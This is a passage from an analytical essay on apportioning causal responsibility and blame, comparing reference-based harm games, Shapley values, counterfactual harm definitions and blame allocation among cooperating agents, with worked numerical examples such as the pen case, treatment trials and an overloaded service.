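In the pen case, if P is 0.2 for the professor's taking a pen and 0.8 for the assistant's, the professor's strength is 0.96 and the assistant's is 0.36. If professors may also take pens and both values of P are 0.8, both strengths are 0.84. Permission therefore lowers the professor's strength and raises the assistant's, as in the repeated experiment. In both cases the strengths add up to more than 1, so they can't serve as shares of the harm.

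The same prediction applies to dice and coins. In an experiment by Kominsky and colleagues, a player wins only if a coin comes up heads and two dice total more than a given number. Participants saw the coin as less of a cause of the win when the required roll was unlikely than when it was almost certain.

The predictions change if either factor alone would have been enough. C was then sufficient whether or not A occurred, but it was not necessary, because A was also present. The strength of C is therefore P(C). The model predicts that breaking a norm makes someone less of a cause in this case, and that A's normality makes no difference.

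Icard and colleagues tested the first of these predictions in two online experiments, each with 480 American participants. Participants read one of four stories, in one of several versions, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a particular person or event caused the outcome. In one story, Billy and Suzy enter a room with a motion detector. Suzy is always supposed to be there, but Billy is supposed to be there only in some versions. The detector goes off if at least one person is in the room in some versions, and only if both are in others. The table gives the average ratings after excluding participants who answered questions about the story incorrectly.

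| Kind of norm | What the outcome needed | Norm broken | Norm followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive (426 participants) | Both factors | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Prescriptive (426 participants) | Either factor | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Statistical (370 participants) | Both factors | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Statistical (370 participants) | Either factor | 3.89 | 4.67 |

The results went in the predicted directions for both kinds of norm. The reversal is good evidence for the model because earlier theories had not predicted it. But the second experiment excluded nearly a quarter of its participants, and neither experiment tested whether people sample alternatives in their heads. Quillien and Lucas (2023) have since developed another model in which people give each candidate cause a graded score by imagining alternatives.

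A harm game can include the same probabilities by drawing each contributor's reference at random. Suppose both factors are necessary. If the draw includes C, C matches its reference and gets 0. If it includes only A, C gets 1, and if it includes neither, C gets 1/2. The average is

share of C = [1 − P(C)] × [1 + P(A)] / 2.

In the pen case, with the same values of 0.2 and 0.8, the professor's share is 0.72, the assistant's is 0.12, and the residual is 0.16. As in the experiments, C's share rises when C is less normal or A is more normal.

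When either factor alone is enough, however, the harm game doesn't match participants' ratings. There is something to divide only if the draw includes neither factor, and each then gets half, so C's share is [1 − P(C)] × [1 − P(A)] / 2. This share rises when C becomes less normal, whereas the ratings fell. So the harm game isn't a general model of how people judge causes, even if the pen case suggests that it is.

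### Causes or blame?

Some psychologists think these experiments measure blame. Participants may want to criticise the professor, and agreeing that he "caused the problem" may be the only way the question lets them do so. This explanation fits Cushman and colleagues' finding that people with opposite moral views about abortion and euthanasia also gave opposite causal judgments about the people who performed the relevant actions.

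Icard and colleagues reply that blame can't easily explain the reversal. Entering the room without permission is worse than entering with it, yet when one person is enough to set off the detector, participants call Billy less of a cause if he had no permission. Icard and colleagues accept that blame may affect some judgments. When both people were needed, breaking a norm had a smaller effect in the one story with a good outcome, perhaps because participants didn't want to credit a wrongdoer with that outcome.

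*Two types of typicality*, by Sytsma, Livengood and Rose, goes further. It starts from the view that saying an agent caused an outcome is normally closer to saying that the agent is responsible for it than to making a purely descriptive claim. They don't argue for this view directly in the paper, but use it to predict how statistical norms affect people's judgments. On this view, the participants understood the question, and philosophers are wrong to expect a purely descriptive answer.

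In *Following the FAD*, Livengood, Sytsma and Rose apply this view to Halpern and Hitchcock's theory. They use a case from Knobe in which a computer crashes if two people log in at once. Lauren, who has permission to log in, and Jane, who doesn't, both log in. *Following the FAD* argues that current theories, including Halpern and Hitchcock's, fail to match ordinary judgments in several variations of the case. It proposes ignoring what is typical and considering only what people are permitted or required to do. *Normal Causes for Normal Effects* (2017) also argues that theories based on abnormality systematically mispredict people's causal judgments.

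In the second experiment by Icard and colleagues, unusual events affected the ratings, which is evidence against dropping statistical norms altogether. But *Two types of typicality* makes its claim mainly about agents, and some of the statistical stories concerned objects such as dice and sprinklers. For dividing blame among agents, the pen results favor giving more weight to rules than to habits.

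This dispute matters in practice when an investigator asks a panel how far each contributor caused a harm, and then asks a manager to adjust the answers for fault. If the panel's answers already express blame, the manager's adjustment counts the same fault a second time. The investigator can reduce this risk by asking the panel only what would have happened under specified alternatives, such as whether the pens would have run out if the professor had not taken one.

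### Should a theory of causation include norms?

Even if people do consider norms when judging causation, they may be wrong to. Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer think norms affect these judgments because of general biases in how people think. As Nappo quotes them, including defaults in a theory of causation would be like including defaults in the probability calculus because people make similar mistakes about probabilities. They also object that a normality ordering is close to a "free parameter", which the modeler can set however they like.

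Blanchard and Schaffer would improve the causal model of the bodyguard case by adding a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison. The victim then survives if there was no poison or if the antidote neutralised it. Since the antidote neutralised nothing, it is not a cause of survival, and nobody has to decide what is normal. Halpern and Hitchcock mention a similar solution and say that it may be preferable. It is less clear how an extra variable could distinguish the gardener's failure from the Queen's, though Blanchard and Schaffer could say that both failures are causes and that treating them differently is a bias.

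The extra variable doesn't help in a harm game, because it leaves H and every share unchanged. Neutralisation happens exactly when there is both poison and an antidote, so the victim survives in the same combinations of conduct as before. A harm game also needs a default. Someone who shares Blanchard and Schaffer's worry could choose absence for everyone, but that is also a reference, and it gives the assistant half of the blame for taking a pen he was allowed to take.

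Halpern and Hitchcock accept that norms make causal judgments partly subjective and dependent on context. They think objectivity belongs in the causal structure, which the equations describe, not in later judgments about which event was responsible. This division corresponds to the one between H and r. They add that people can defend or criticise a choice of defaults with reasons, as a lawyer would have to in court.

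Nappo argues that we often have no independent way to make this choice. He describes a railway switch that sends trains at random along a mountain line or a coastal line. One day the coastal line is blocked, the switch sends the train through the mountains, and the train arrives. The switch's position seems clearly to be a cause of the arrival, but neither position is more frequent, more proper or more natural. To get the right verdict from the ordering, we have to choose the ordering to fit that verdict.

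A random draw solves this particular problem in a harm game. If the reference is an equal chance of either line, the train fails to arrive with probability 0.5, so the mountain position gets a share of −0.5, which credits it with avoiding half an accident. But Nappo's broader worry is still serious for blame. If an investigator already believes that the professor is to blame and chooses a reference that confirms it, the calculation provides no further support for that belief. The investigator should choose the reference and write down the reasons before seeing any shares.

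Nappo also describes engineers who clear a blocked line just in time to save a train. He thinks that clearing it caused the train's safe arrival, even if the engineers activate the clearing system every day as a precaution. They get no credit if the reference is their habit, because they did what they do every day, but they get all the credit if the reference is leaving the system off. Nappo relies on his own intuition, but many people would probably share it, and it suggests that habit is a poor guide even to some judgments that have nothing to do with wrongdoing.

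In another of his examples, a dog catches a ball just before it would have hit a transparent partition. Both the dog's catch and the partition are unusual, and either alone would have stopped the ball from reaching Billy. Halpern and Hitchcock's account counts the partition as a cause, although the ball never touched it. A harm game with both absent as the reference has the same problem and gives each a half share. Adding norms doesn't help identify which of two sufficient factors actually produced the outcome.

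The norm must also describe conduct. *Graded Causation and Defaults* notes that the department's rule about pens works because we can tell that the professor broke it before deciding whether he caused the problem. If the rule were "don't cause problems", we would have to decide whether he caused the problem before we could tell whether he broke the rule, so the rule couldn't help us identify the cause.

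### Counting a rule twice

A rule that affects the shares can easily affect them again when someone sets a penalty. Suppose the quotas in the overload example are 40, 40 and 20. With the quotas as the reference, A's share is 20 and B's is 10, which are also the amounts by which they exceeded their quotas. If the operator then multiplies each share by the size of the breach, A's figure is 400 and B's is 100. Dividing the harm of 30 in that proportion gives A 24 and B 6.

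The operator could instead use absence as the reference for A and B, leaving out their quotas. If C's 20 units are part of the background, A and B get 15 each. Weighting these shares by the size of each breach then gives 20 and 10.

| Where the quotas for A and B enter | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 15 | 15 |
| In the reference only | 20 | 10 |
| In the later weighting only | 20 | 10 |
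| In both | 24 | 6 |

The two middle rows agree because A and B started with equal shares under absence. In other cases, it can matter when the rule is applied. Applying it later is especially risky for failures to act, because weighting for fault can't raise a share of zero, as the idle monitor showed. If the reference is that everyone waters the plants, the gardener's share is above zero, but it depends on how many other people could have watered them, and someone then has to move those people's shares to him.

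Using a rule in both steps is sometimes justified. A company might have to pay for the damage its breach caused and also pay a fine, because compensation and punishment have different purposes. The objection applies when both steps are meant to measure the same thing, as when the operator divides a single repair bill. An operator who wants to charge disproportionately more for larger breaches can decide that openly instead of doing it by accident.

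For most allocations, I would put the required conduct in the reference and leave the later step for facts that the reference omits, such as what the contributor knew or intended. If the reference is that nobody spills gasoline or throws cigarettes, Bob's share is half of the harm even if he threw his cigarette maliciously. Increasing his penalty for malice then accounts for a fact that the calculation has not used.

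## A stated default or the best alternative as the reference

One can argue for comparing what a contributor did with its absence, its usual behavior or what the rules require. Someone who asks about harm can also simply state which comparison they mean, as a doctor does when asking how a patient would have fared on a placebo. Other approaches compare what a contributor did with the best it could have done, or with what whoever took its place would have done.

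### Counterfactual harm

Richens and colleagues make the named comparison part of their definition of harm. Someone asks whether an action a harmed a person, and states a default action, ā. A causal model then works out what would have happened under ā, given everything known about what did happen under a. If U measures how well off the person is, the counterfactual harm of a is

harm = E[max(0, U under ā − U under a)],

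where E averages over whatever the evidence leaves uncertain. The benefit is the same expression with the two utilities swapped. Harm therefore counts only the cases in which the default would have been better for the person, and benefit counts only those in which it would have been worse. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between a and ā.

Their main example is two treatments that each save 80 percent of patients. In their model, each patient has three independent hidden traits. Half of all patients would recover without treatment, 40 percent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 percent have a fatal allergy to treatment 2. Treatment 1 fails only resistant patients who would not recover without treatment, so 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 percent of its patients die. Treatment 2 kills the allergic patients and cures everyone else, so 20 percent of its patients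 die too.

If the default is no treatment, the harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for treatment 2, as in the discussion of absence. The same model gives the harm of each action relative to each of the other possible defaults.

| Action | Benefit against no treatment | Harm against no treatment | Harm against treatment 1 | Harm against treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
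| Treatment 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0 |

Compared with no treatment, both treatments have a net benefit of 0.3. A harm game that used the probability of death as H would not distinguish between them, because H(a) − H(r) is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 for both. Out of every hundred people given treatment 2, the forty it saves would offset the ten it kills. To count those ten deaths as harm, we have to calculate the game separately for each kind of patient and add up the harms before subtracting any benefits.

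The figure of 0.1 depends on assuming that the traits are independent. Treatment 2 would harm nobody if all the allergic patients would have died untreated, but its harm would be 0.2 if they would all have recovered untreated. A trial would record the same survival rates in both cases, so we can't work out from survival rates alone how many people the treatment killed who would otherwise have lived. Richens and colleagues accept that their definition needs a causal model, but say it may still be possible to put an upper limit on the harm when the model is unknown.

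Separating harm from benefit can change a decision. The definition was applied to trial data on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, with a dose of zero as the default. Near the dose with the greatest average effect, small gains in effect came with large increases in harm. A doctor could cut the expected harm by 90 percent by choosing a lower dose, while giving up only 2 percent of the effect.

### Choosing the default

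Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing ā. They leave the choice to whoever asks the question, just as a researcher running a trial decides what the control group receives. In an appendix, they work through variations on the treatment example and infer the default from how someone would naturally ask about each. Four of these variations concern a patient who dies. The last column of the table uses the model above.

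| What happened | Default | Chance that she would have lived under the default |
|---|---|---|
| She took treatment 1, and someone asks if it harmed her | No treatment | 0 |
| Guidelines called for treatment 1, but the doctor gave her nothing | Treatment 1 | 0.6 |
| The doctor followed guidelines and gave her treatment 2, and she had an allergic reaction | No treatment | 0.5 |
| A passer-by with no duty of care did nothing | No treatment | 0 |

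The fifth case is a badly designed trial in which the untreated patients receive extra care. Someone who asks about the benefit of treatment 1 probably wants to know about the drug, so it should be compared with a placebo, leaving out the effects of the extra care.

The guidelines set the default in the second row but not in the third. Richens and colleagues explain that the third question is about the treatment itself, regardless of what the doctor was supposed to do. That is reasonable, but the parties to a dispute can ask different questions about the same death. The patient's family asks whether treatment 2 harmed her, and there is a 50 percent chance that it did. The hospital asks whether the doctor did worse than the guidelines required, and the doctor did not. A fund that compensates people for injuries from medicines should ask the family's question, while a panel deciding whether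 to discipline the doctor should ask the hospital's.

The default can also be a choice that someone has already made. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100, and an AI assistant takes over the investment. The default is to leave the money invested. If the assistant cancels the investment and returns the $80, their formula gives an expected harm of about $51 and an expected benefit of about $31. If the default were to hold cash, keeping the investment would have an expected harm of $31 and an expected benefit of $51. The choice of default therefore determines whether the assistant is responsible for the gains Alice missed or for her losses.

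A stated default makes the comparison explicit but doesn't give a reason for it. If the parties agreed on the default beforehand, as with the standard substitute in the overload contract, their agreement is the reason. If one party states it afterwards, the others can fairly ask for an argument, which will usually come from habit, a rule or the purpose of the inquiry.

### A default action or a default utility

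Beckers and colleagues define harm using a default utility, d, a level of well-being against which to judge how the person fared. They think it is a mistake to use a default action instead. In their definition, an act harms someone if two conditions hold.

1. The person's utility is below d.
2. The agent had some alternative such that the act, rather than the alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

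Like the default action, d depends on context. A waiter in the United States can expect a tip, so a customer who leaves none harms him by leaving him below d. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, d is lower, and the customer merely fails to benefit him.

The second condition uses a definition of causation from Halpern's work, which lets us hold some facts fixed while changing the act. Beckers and colleagues apply it to an autonomous car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. The driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over, so the autonomous car steers into a safety fence and injures him. Let Bob's utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 after hitting the fence and 0 after hitting the other car, and let d be 1. Suppose the car could only steer into the fence or carry on. If we hold fixed the fact that it didn't hit the stationary car, Bob would have been unhurt had it carried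 on, so steering into the fence harmed him.

However, carrying on would really have led to the worse crash, so they add a stricter notion, "strict harm," which also requires that the person did no better than he really would have under the alternative. If the car had only two options, it did not strictly harm Bob. But Bob says that he could have swerved safely if the car had alerted him. If he is right and we add alerting him to the list of options, the car strictly harmed him. The disagreement is about which options belong on the list, and the definition doesn't settle that.

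With default actions, the same disagreement arises over which action to use as the default. Steering into the fence benefited Bob by 0.5 compared with carrying on, but harmed him by 0.5 compared with alerting him, again if he is right about his driving.

Beckers and colleagues object to default actions mainly because the default action can never count as harmful. Suppose a doctor prescribes the recommended medicine and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction. The doctor clearly harmed the patient, they say, but the obvious default is to prescribe that medicine, so the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that no action is harmful compared with itself, and that the default is only a baseline and need not be the morally preferable action. The effect of the medicine can be found by comparing it with no treatment.

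This reply successfully defends the definition. The objection still works against always using the recommended action as the default, because that policy misses injuries caused by good practice. A harm game that uses compliance as its reference misses them too. It can show that a doctor who followed the guidelines is not to blame, but her zero share doesn't mean the medicine was safe.

They also object that Richens and colleagues let the modeler choose which causal paths to count, such as whether to include the extra care in the badly designed trial, and give no principle for choosing. Richens and colleagues answer that researchers who measure treatment effects make the same choice. They do, but they can report several effects, whereas an advocate can choose the one that helps a client. The objection therefore stands, and it also applies to how other contributors react when we change one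 contributor's conduct.

Richens and colleagues reply that a default utility blames too many people. In their example, Alice has no duty to give Bob her golf club and keeps it. Eve then robs Bob, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. For Eve to count as harming Bob, the default utility d has to be higher than his utility after the robbery. But Bob would have been better off if Alice had given him the club, so both conditions hold for her too, and she also counts as harming him.

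A harm game avoids this because each contributor has its own reference. If Alice's reference is keeping the club and Eve's is not robbing Bob, the game assigns the whole loss to Eve and none to Alice. Beckers and colleagues allow d to depend on context, so they could respond by using a lower d when judging Alice. But the only reason to lower it for her and not for Eve is that Alice was entitled to keep her club, which is a judgment about her default action.

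In another of their examples, someone else repairs the harm. Bob has $1. Alice steals $K from him through his credit card, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him $K. If d is the utility of having $1, Bob does not end up below d, so by the definition Alice did him no harm. The definition gives the right answer only if d is at least 1 + K, which would mean that Bob should expect more money the more Alice steals. If the references are instead no theft and no gift, and Eve's gift is treated as her own act, Alice's share of the loss is K and Eve's is −K. The shares add up to Bob's net loss of zero, and the theft is still counted against Alice.

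Both objections seem sound, and both arise because d describes how the victim should have fared, while the dispute is about what each of several people did. For the same reason, a default utility can't define a harm game by itself. Defining H requires specifying the conduct of every contributor outside the coalition, which a level of well-being doesn't do. A default utility can still set how much harm is acceptable. If the customers of the overloaded service had agreed to tolerate 5 units of overload, for example, the operator could count only the harm above that level.

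Richens and colleagues' last main objection concerns the alternative an act is compared with. As they describe it, the quantitative version of Beckers and colleagues' definition measures an act against whichever alternative would have been best for the person. In the treatment example, a patient who dies after treatment 1 then counts as harmed if treatment 2 would have saved her. If d is set to the utility of surviving and every patient counts equally, that harm is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The harm from treatment 2 is also 0.16, because 80 percent of the allergic patients would have survived on treatment 1, so the comparison no longer distinguishes the treatment that kills people from the one that doesn't.

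This is a good reason not to use the best alternative as the reference when assessing a medicine. Richens and colleagues accept that the best alternative may be the right comparison for a doctor who knows how each patient would respond and should choose accordingly. Whether it is suitable for dividing blame depends on what we can expect contributors to know and do.

### The best that each coalition could have done

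People blame the passer-by who pressed button 99 on the torture machine because she could just as easily have pressed 0, and taking the best alternative as the reference accounts for this.

Triantafyllou and colleagues use this comparison for AI agents that work together over a series of steps. Each agent has a policy, which says what it does in each situation. J is the expected return, the total reward that the agents can expect to earn together, with later rewards counting for less. The group's inefficiency is the gap between the highest possible J and the J that its actual policies achieve. For a coalition S, the marginal inefficiency is

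Δ(S) = J(best policies for S, actual policies of the rest) − J(actual policies of everyone).

Δ(S) is the return that coalition S could have added by acting optimally while everyone else acted as they did. The agents' blame is the Shapley value of Δ. Like the dual game, Δ starts from what happened and measures how much a coalition could have improved on it. But an agent's reference may differ between coalitions, because the members of S do whatever is best for S, whereas in the dual game each contributor returns to the same reference in every coalition.

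To apply this to the overloaded service, we first have to decide what counts as best. If only harm matters, every agent can do its best by sending nothing, and the shares are the same 11.67, 11.67 and 6.67 that we got from absence. By the same reasoning, a hospital should treat nobody, because then its treatments could not kill anyone. The objective therefore has to include benefits. Richens and colleagues include them by subtracting the harm, multiplied by a weight, from the patient's utility. Treatment 1 then scores 0.8, and treatment 2 scores 0.8 minus a tenth of the weight. Giving no treatment harms nobody but scores only 0.5.

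Suppose each unit of work adds 1 to the return if A sends it, 2 if B does and 3 if C does, while each unit of overload subtracts 5 from it. A, B and C sent all the work they had available, which was 60, 50 and 20 units respectively. The actual return is 60 + 100 + 60 − 150 = 70.

| Coalition | Best change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| A | A sends 30 less | 120 |
| B | B sends 30 less | 90 |
| C | C sends 20 less | 40 |
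| A and B | A sends 30 less | 120 |
| A and C | A sends 30 less | 120 |
| B and C | B sends 30 less | 90 |
| All three | A sends 30 less | 120 |

B's reference is 20 units when it acts alone or with C, and 50 units when A is in the coalition, because A's work is less valuable and should be cut first. The Shapley shares are 68.33 for A, 38.33 for B and 13.33 for C. They add up to 120 rather than the full 150 that the overload cost, because preventing the overload would have meant losing 30 worth of A's work.

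We could also have taken the best plan for the whole group, with loads of 30, 50 and 20, as a fixed reference for all three agents. A would then get all 120, as in the quota row of the original table. The two methods differ in what they assume the agents owed one another. With the fixed plan, B and C may assume that A will do its part. With marginal inefficiency, both are partly to blame for not making up for A's failure, even though no sensible plan would have cut C's valuable work. Marginal inefficiency suits a team whose members can see what the others are doing and are supposed to compensate for it, but the fixed plan is fairer for agents that work separately.

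### Better conduct, more blame

As mentioned at the start, Triantafyllou and colleagues worried about incentives because an agent's Shapley share of the blame can rise when the agent switches to a policy that is at least as good for the group, while the other agents' policies stay the same. They call the requirement that this never happen "performance monotonicity."

In an example from one of their proofs, two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2 once, and earn the following joint reward.

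| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Agent 1 chooses 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1 chooses 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

Suppose both choose 0 and earn nothing. Either could have raised the reward to 2 by choosing 2, and together they could have done no better. Δ is therefore 2 for each agent alone and 2 for the pair, so each gets a share of 1.

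Now suppose agent 1 chooses 1 instead, and agent 2 still chooses 0. The reward rises to 0.9. Agent 1 could have added another 1.1 by choosing 2, but agent 2 can no longer change the reward. Agent 1 therefore gets all the blame, and its share rises from 1 to 1.1 even though its choice improved the group's result by 0.9.

Agent 1's mediocre choice removed agent 2's opportunity to put things right, so agent 1 now bears all the blame, although the group's total fell from 2 to 1.1.

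Replacing the Shapley value with another rule that assigns the whole inefficiency would not help. In the first situation the agents are interchangeable, so any such rule that treats equals equally must give each of them 1. In the second, any such rule that gives zero to an agent that could not have improved matters must give agent 1 the whole 1.1. Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no rule can have all three properties and also satisfy performance monotonicity.

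They consider two rules under which the agents' shares of blame don't add up exactly to the total inefficiency. One blames each agent for its own marginal inefficiency, as in testing contributors one at a time. The other, which they call average participation, divides each possible coalition's marginal inefficiency equally among the members who could make a difference to some coalition, then averages the results.

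| Rule | Agent 1's blame when it chooses 0 | Agent 1's blame when it chooses 1 | Total blame in each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1 | 1.1 | 2, then 1.1 |
| Own marginal inefficiency | 2 | 1.1 | 4, then 1.1 |
| Average participation | 1 | 0.73 | 2, then 0.73 |

Both alternatives reduce agent 1's blame when it does better. The first assigns 4 units of blame for an inefficiency of 2, and the second leaves a third of the 1.1 unassigned. In general, average participation guarantees that blame moves in the right direction only if the change of policy doesn't alter which agents could make a difference.

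A fixed reference doesn't reliably solve the problem. Three pairs of choices earn the maximum reward of 2, so any of them could be the reference. If both agents should have chosen 2, agent 1's share of the blame rises from 1 to 1.1, as before. If agent 1 should have chosen 2 and agent 2 should have chosen 0, agent 1's share falls from 2 to 1.1, as we would want. If agent 1 should have chosen 0 and agent 2 should have chosen 2, agent 1's share rises from 0 to 0.1. The second reference works because it makes agent 1 solely responsible for the task from the start. A designer who wants to reward improvement may therefore do better to assign tasks clearly than to look for a better formula.

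Triantafyllou and colleagues also found the violation in a simulation. One agent steers a figure across a grid where some squares carry penalties, and a second agent can override the first for a small penalty. The second agent plans its overrides using an estimate of how often the first will follow the best route. It helps the group most when this estimate is accurate, so its blame should be lowest then. Both alternative rules gave this result, but under the Shapley value the second agent could have reduced its blame by planning with a wrong estimate.

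The violation matters most when agents learn from the blame they receive, because they may learn to avoid partial improvements. It matters less in a single inquiry after an accident, when nobody can change what they did. Even then, agent 1 could reasonably complain that it did more than agent 2 and got all the blame.

### Is it blameworthy to fall short of the best?

In an example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, two drivers approach a junction below the speed limit. One runs a stop sign, but nothing she could have done differently would have prevented the crash. The other would probably have avoided it by driving faster than the limit. Comparing each driver with the best alternative puts more of the blame on the second, although only the first broke a rule. The researchers recognise this difficulty and say their method should complement rule-based judgments.

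We could restrict the comparison to the best lawful alternative. The second driver then gets no blame, because he could not lawfully have avoided the crash. The first driver gets none either, because we assumed that nothing she could have done would have helped, so the harm is residual. She can still pay a fine for running the stop sign.

The comparison should also account for what a contributor could have known. Suppose a doctor can't identify the hidden traits in the treatment example. Each treatment saves 80 percent of patients and she can do no better, so her inefficiency is zero whichever she uses. If a test revealed all three traits, she could save everyone except those who would have died untreated, were resistant to treatment 1 and were allergic to treatment 2. They make up 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04 of patients, so 96 percent would survive. The gap of 0.16 equals the harm measured against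 the best alternative in hindsight. Whether she is to blame for the gap depends on whether the test existed and was worth its cost.

Marginal inefficiency compares expected returns, so it does not blame an agent for bad luck. It is less fair about other agents' behavior, because it measures S against the best response to what the others actually did, which S may have had no way of knowing. The investigator may not know it either, so Triantafyllou and colleagues also study blame when the other agents' policies are estimates. In their simulations, using a single best estimate typically blamed an agent too much. Assigning the lowest blame consistent with the evidence never did, but it assigned less blame as the uncertainty grew.

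Even with perfect information, nearly everyone does less than the best they could. A passer-by who gives a stranger directions could also have walked her to the door, and we don't blame him for not doing so. Using the best alternative as the reference would blame people for every such shortfall. Ignoring small shortfalls would help, but some large ones are innocent too, such as refusing to risk one's life for a stranger. We hold it against the passer-by at the torture machine that the better option would have required no sacrifice from her. The objective therefore has to include the contributor's own sacrifices and risks, with enough weight that the best alternative is something we could ask of people.

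The method also assumes a common goal. The agents that Triantafyllou and colleagues study share one return, so it makes sense to ask how far each held the group back. The three agents at the overloaded service may work for rival companies, and A's owner could dispute that A's work was worth only a third as much as C's. If C's work were worth 1 and A's 3, the best plan would cut C's load before A's. For independent parties, a rule or an agreed default is easier to defend because nobody has to compare the value of their work. The best alternative is better suited to a single organisation trying to find where its performance could improve.

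### Whoever would have taken the place

When a company asks whether an employee caused a loss, it may want to know whether someone else in the same job would have done better. The reference is then what that other person would have done.

Some evidence suggests that people think about responsibility this way. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, propose that people imagine someone else in a person's place and estimate how likely the outcome would have been to change. If so, they should hold someone more responsible when that person would have been harder to replace. In three experiments, Wu and Gerstenberg varied the number of possible replacements and the probability that each would have been available. Their model predicted participants' judgments well in both social and physical settings, and better than models based only on what participants had observed.

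Suppose a contractor dumps waste for a customer, causing harm of 10. If he had refused, the customer would have asked k other contractors, each of them available with probability p and willing to do the same. The harm would have been avoided only if none was available, so the contractor's share is

10 × (1 − p)^k.

With no other contractors, he gets all 10. With two others, each available half the time, he gets 2.5, and the other 7.5 is residual. With ten such contractors, he gets about 0.01.

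This calculation gives full weight to the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway. The more people are willing to do the same wrong, the less blame each gets for doing it. Wu and Gerstenberg's results suggest that people give the excuse some weight, but that doesn't show that they should. The figure of 2.5 is useful to a regulator who wants to know how much dumping would stop if this contractor lost his licence, but it is a poor measure of what he did wrong.

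The answer depends on which substitute is used. If the reference is a competent and law-abiding contractor, who would have refused, the share is 10 however many others would have agreed. Comparing the contractor with the customer's actual second choice measures the difference his participation made, while comparing him with a competent substitute tests whether he fell below the standard for the job, which is close to using a norm. Anyone who proposes a substitute as the reference has to say which kind they mean. The same choice arises when an operator compares an AI agent with another model.

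There may also be too few substitutes to replace everyone who failed. Suppose two monitors guard separate gates and both fail, with harm of 10 at each gate. The operator had one spare monitor, which would have worked. Replacing either monitor reduces the harm by 10. If we try to replace both, the spare can guard only one gate, so the harm still falls by 10. Each monitor's share is therefore 5, and the remaining 10 units of harm are residual. Giving each monitor its own working substitute would have assigned them 10 each, but that assumes the operator had two spares.

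## How the other contributors respond when one is switched

The contractor who dumped waste got a small share of the blame if other contractors would have taken the job had he refused it. His share depended on how other people would have responded, which most of the earlier calculations ignored. In the overload example, we removed A's load but kept B's and C's the same. A real agent might watch for spare capacity and send more work when A sent less. A reference is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the other contributors' actions stay fixed or adapt.

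### Switching actions and switching policies

Richens and colleagues discuss a case in which Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs. If she hadn't, Eve would have robbed him a moment later. Let the loss of the clubs be a harm of 1, and let the reference behavior be that neither Alice nor Eve robs him.

One method is to switch each person's action to their reference action. If Alice robbed Bob and Eve didn't, Eve's action already matches her reference, so her share of the blame is 0 and Alice's is 1.

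The other method is to switch policies. Alice's policy was to rob Bob, and Eve's was to rob him if Alice didn't. The reference policy for both is never to rob him. The value of a coalition is then

v(S) = H(actual policies of S, reference policies of the rest) − H(reference policies of everyone),

where calculating H now includes working out what each person would do under those policies. If only Eve follows her actual policy, Alice leaves Bob alone, Eve robs him, and the harm is 1.

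| What we switch | Value of Alice alone | Value of Eve alone | Value of both | Share of Alice | Share of Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Policies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Changing only Alice's policy wouldn't have saved the clubs, and neither would changing only Eve's. Changing both would have, so each gets half the blame, even though Eve did nothing.

An investigator can also reach a third answer by accident, if the model predicts Eve's response realistically but doesn't list her as a contributor. Bob then loses his clubs whatever Alice does, so the whole loss is residual and nobody is blamed, even though Alice committed the robbery. The model should therefore either include anyone whose response affects the harm as a player in the game or hold that person's action fixed.

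If Bob wants compensation, switching actions gives the right answer, because compensation depends on who took his clubs. If the police want to know how they could have protected him, they should switch policies, because stopping only one of the two thieves would have achieved nothing.

Switching policies is a poor way to set compensation because Alice's share, like the contractor's, falls as more people are willing to do the same wrong. If nine other people would each have robbed Bob had nobody else done so, Alice would owe him a tenth of the value of his clubs.

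The evidence about what Eve would have done is also weaker than the evidence about what Alice did, because it has to be inferred rather than witnessed. If Eve would have robbed Bob with probability q, the shares are 1 − q/2 for Alice and q/2 for Eve. If q is 0.4, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, but any estimate of q would rest on guesses about a plan that Eve never carried out.

Beckers and colleagues give a more serious example of the same kind. A military drone bombs a camp without having established whether the camp holds rebels or refugees. It kills the refugees, whom the rebels were about to kill anyway. Beckers and colleagues think the drone harmed the refugees, and their definition allows for this by holding fixed that the rebels' attack killed no one. Switching actions also holds this fixed and assigns all the deaths to the drone.

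### Responses that should count

Holding actions fixed can also give the wrong answer. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) describes a variation on the bodyguard case. The assassin is an old friend of the bodyguard and wants him to look important. He poisons the coffee only because he has seen the bodyguard add an antidote, and the victim survives.

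We take no poison and no antidote as the reference and count a death as 1. If we switch actions, the assassin alone has a value of 1, because his poison would have killed the victim without the antidote. The bodyguard alone has a value of 0, and so do the two together. The assassin's share is 1/2 and the bodyguard's is −1/2, so the bodyguard gets credit for a rescue that his friend staged. If we switch policies, the assassin uses poison only if there is an antidote, so the victim survives in every combination. Both shares are then 0, which seems right.

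Accounting for how others respond can also assign some of the blame to someone who encouraged a harmful act. In another of their examples, one guard loads a gun for a second guard, who doesn't fire it. A third guard then kills a prisoner with a different gun. If the third guard would have fired in any case, he gets all the blame. If he fired only because he saw the first guard loading the gun, he and the first guard each get half.

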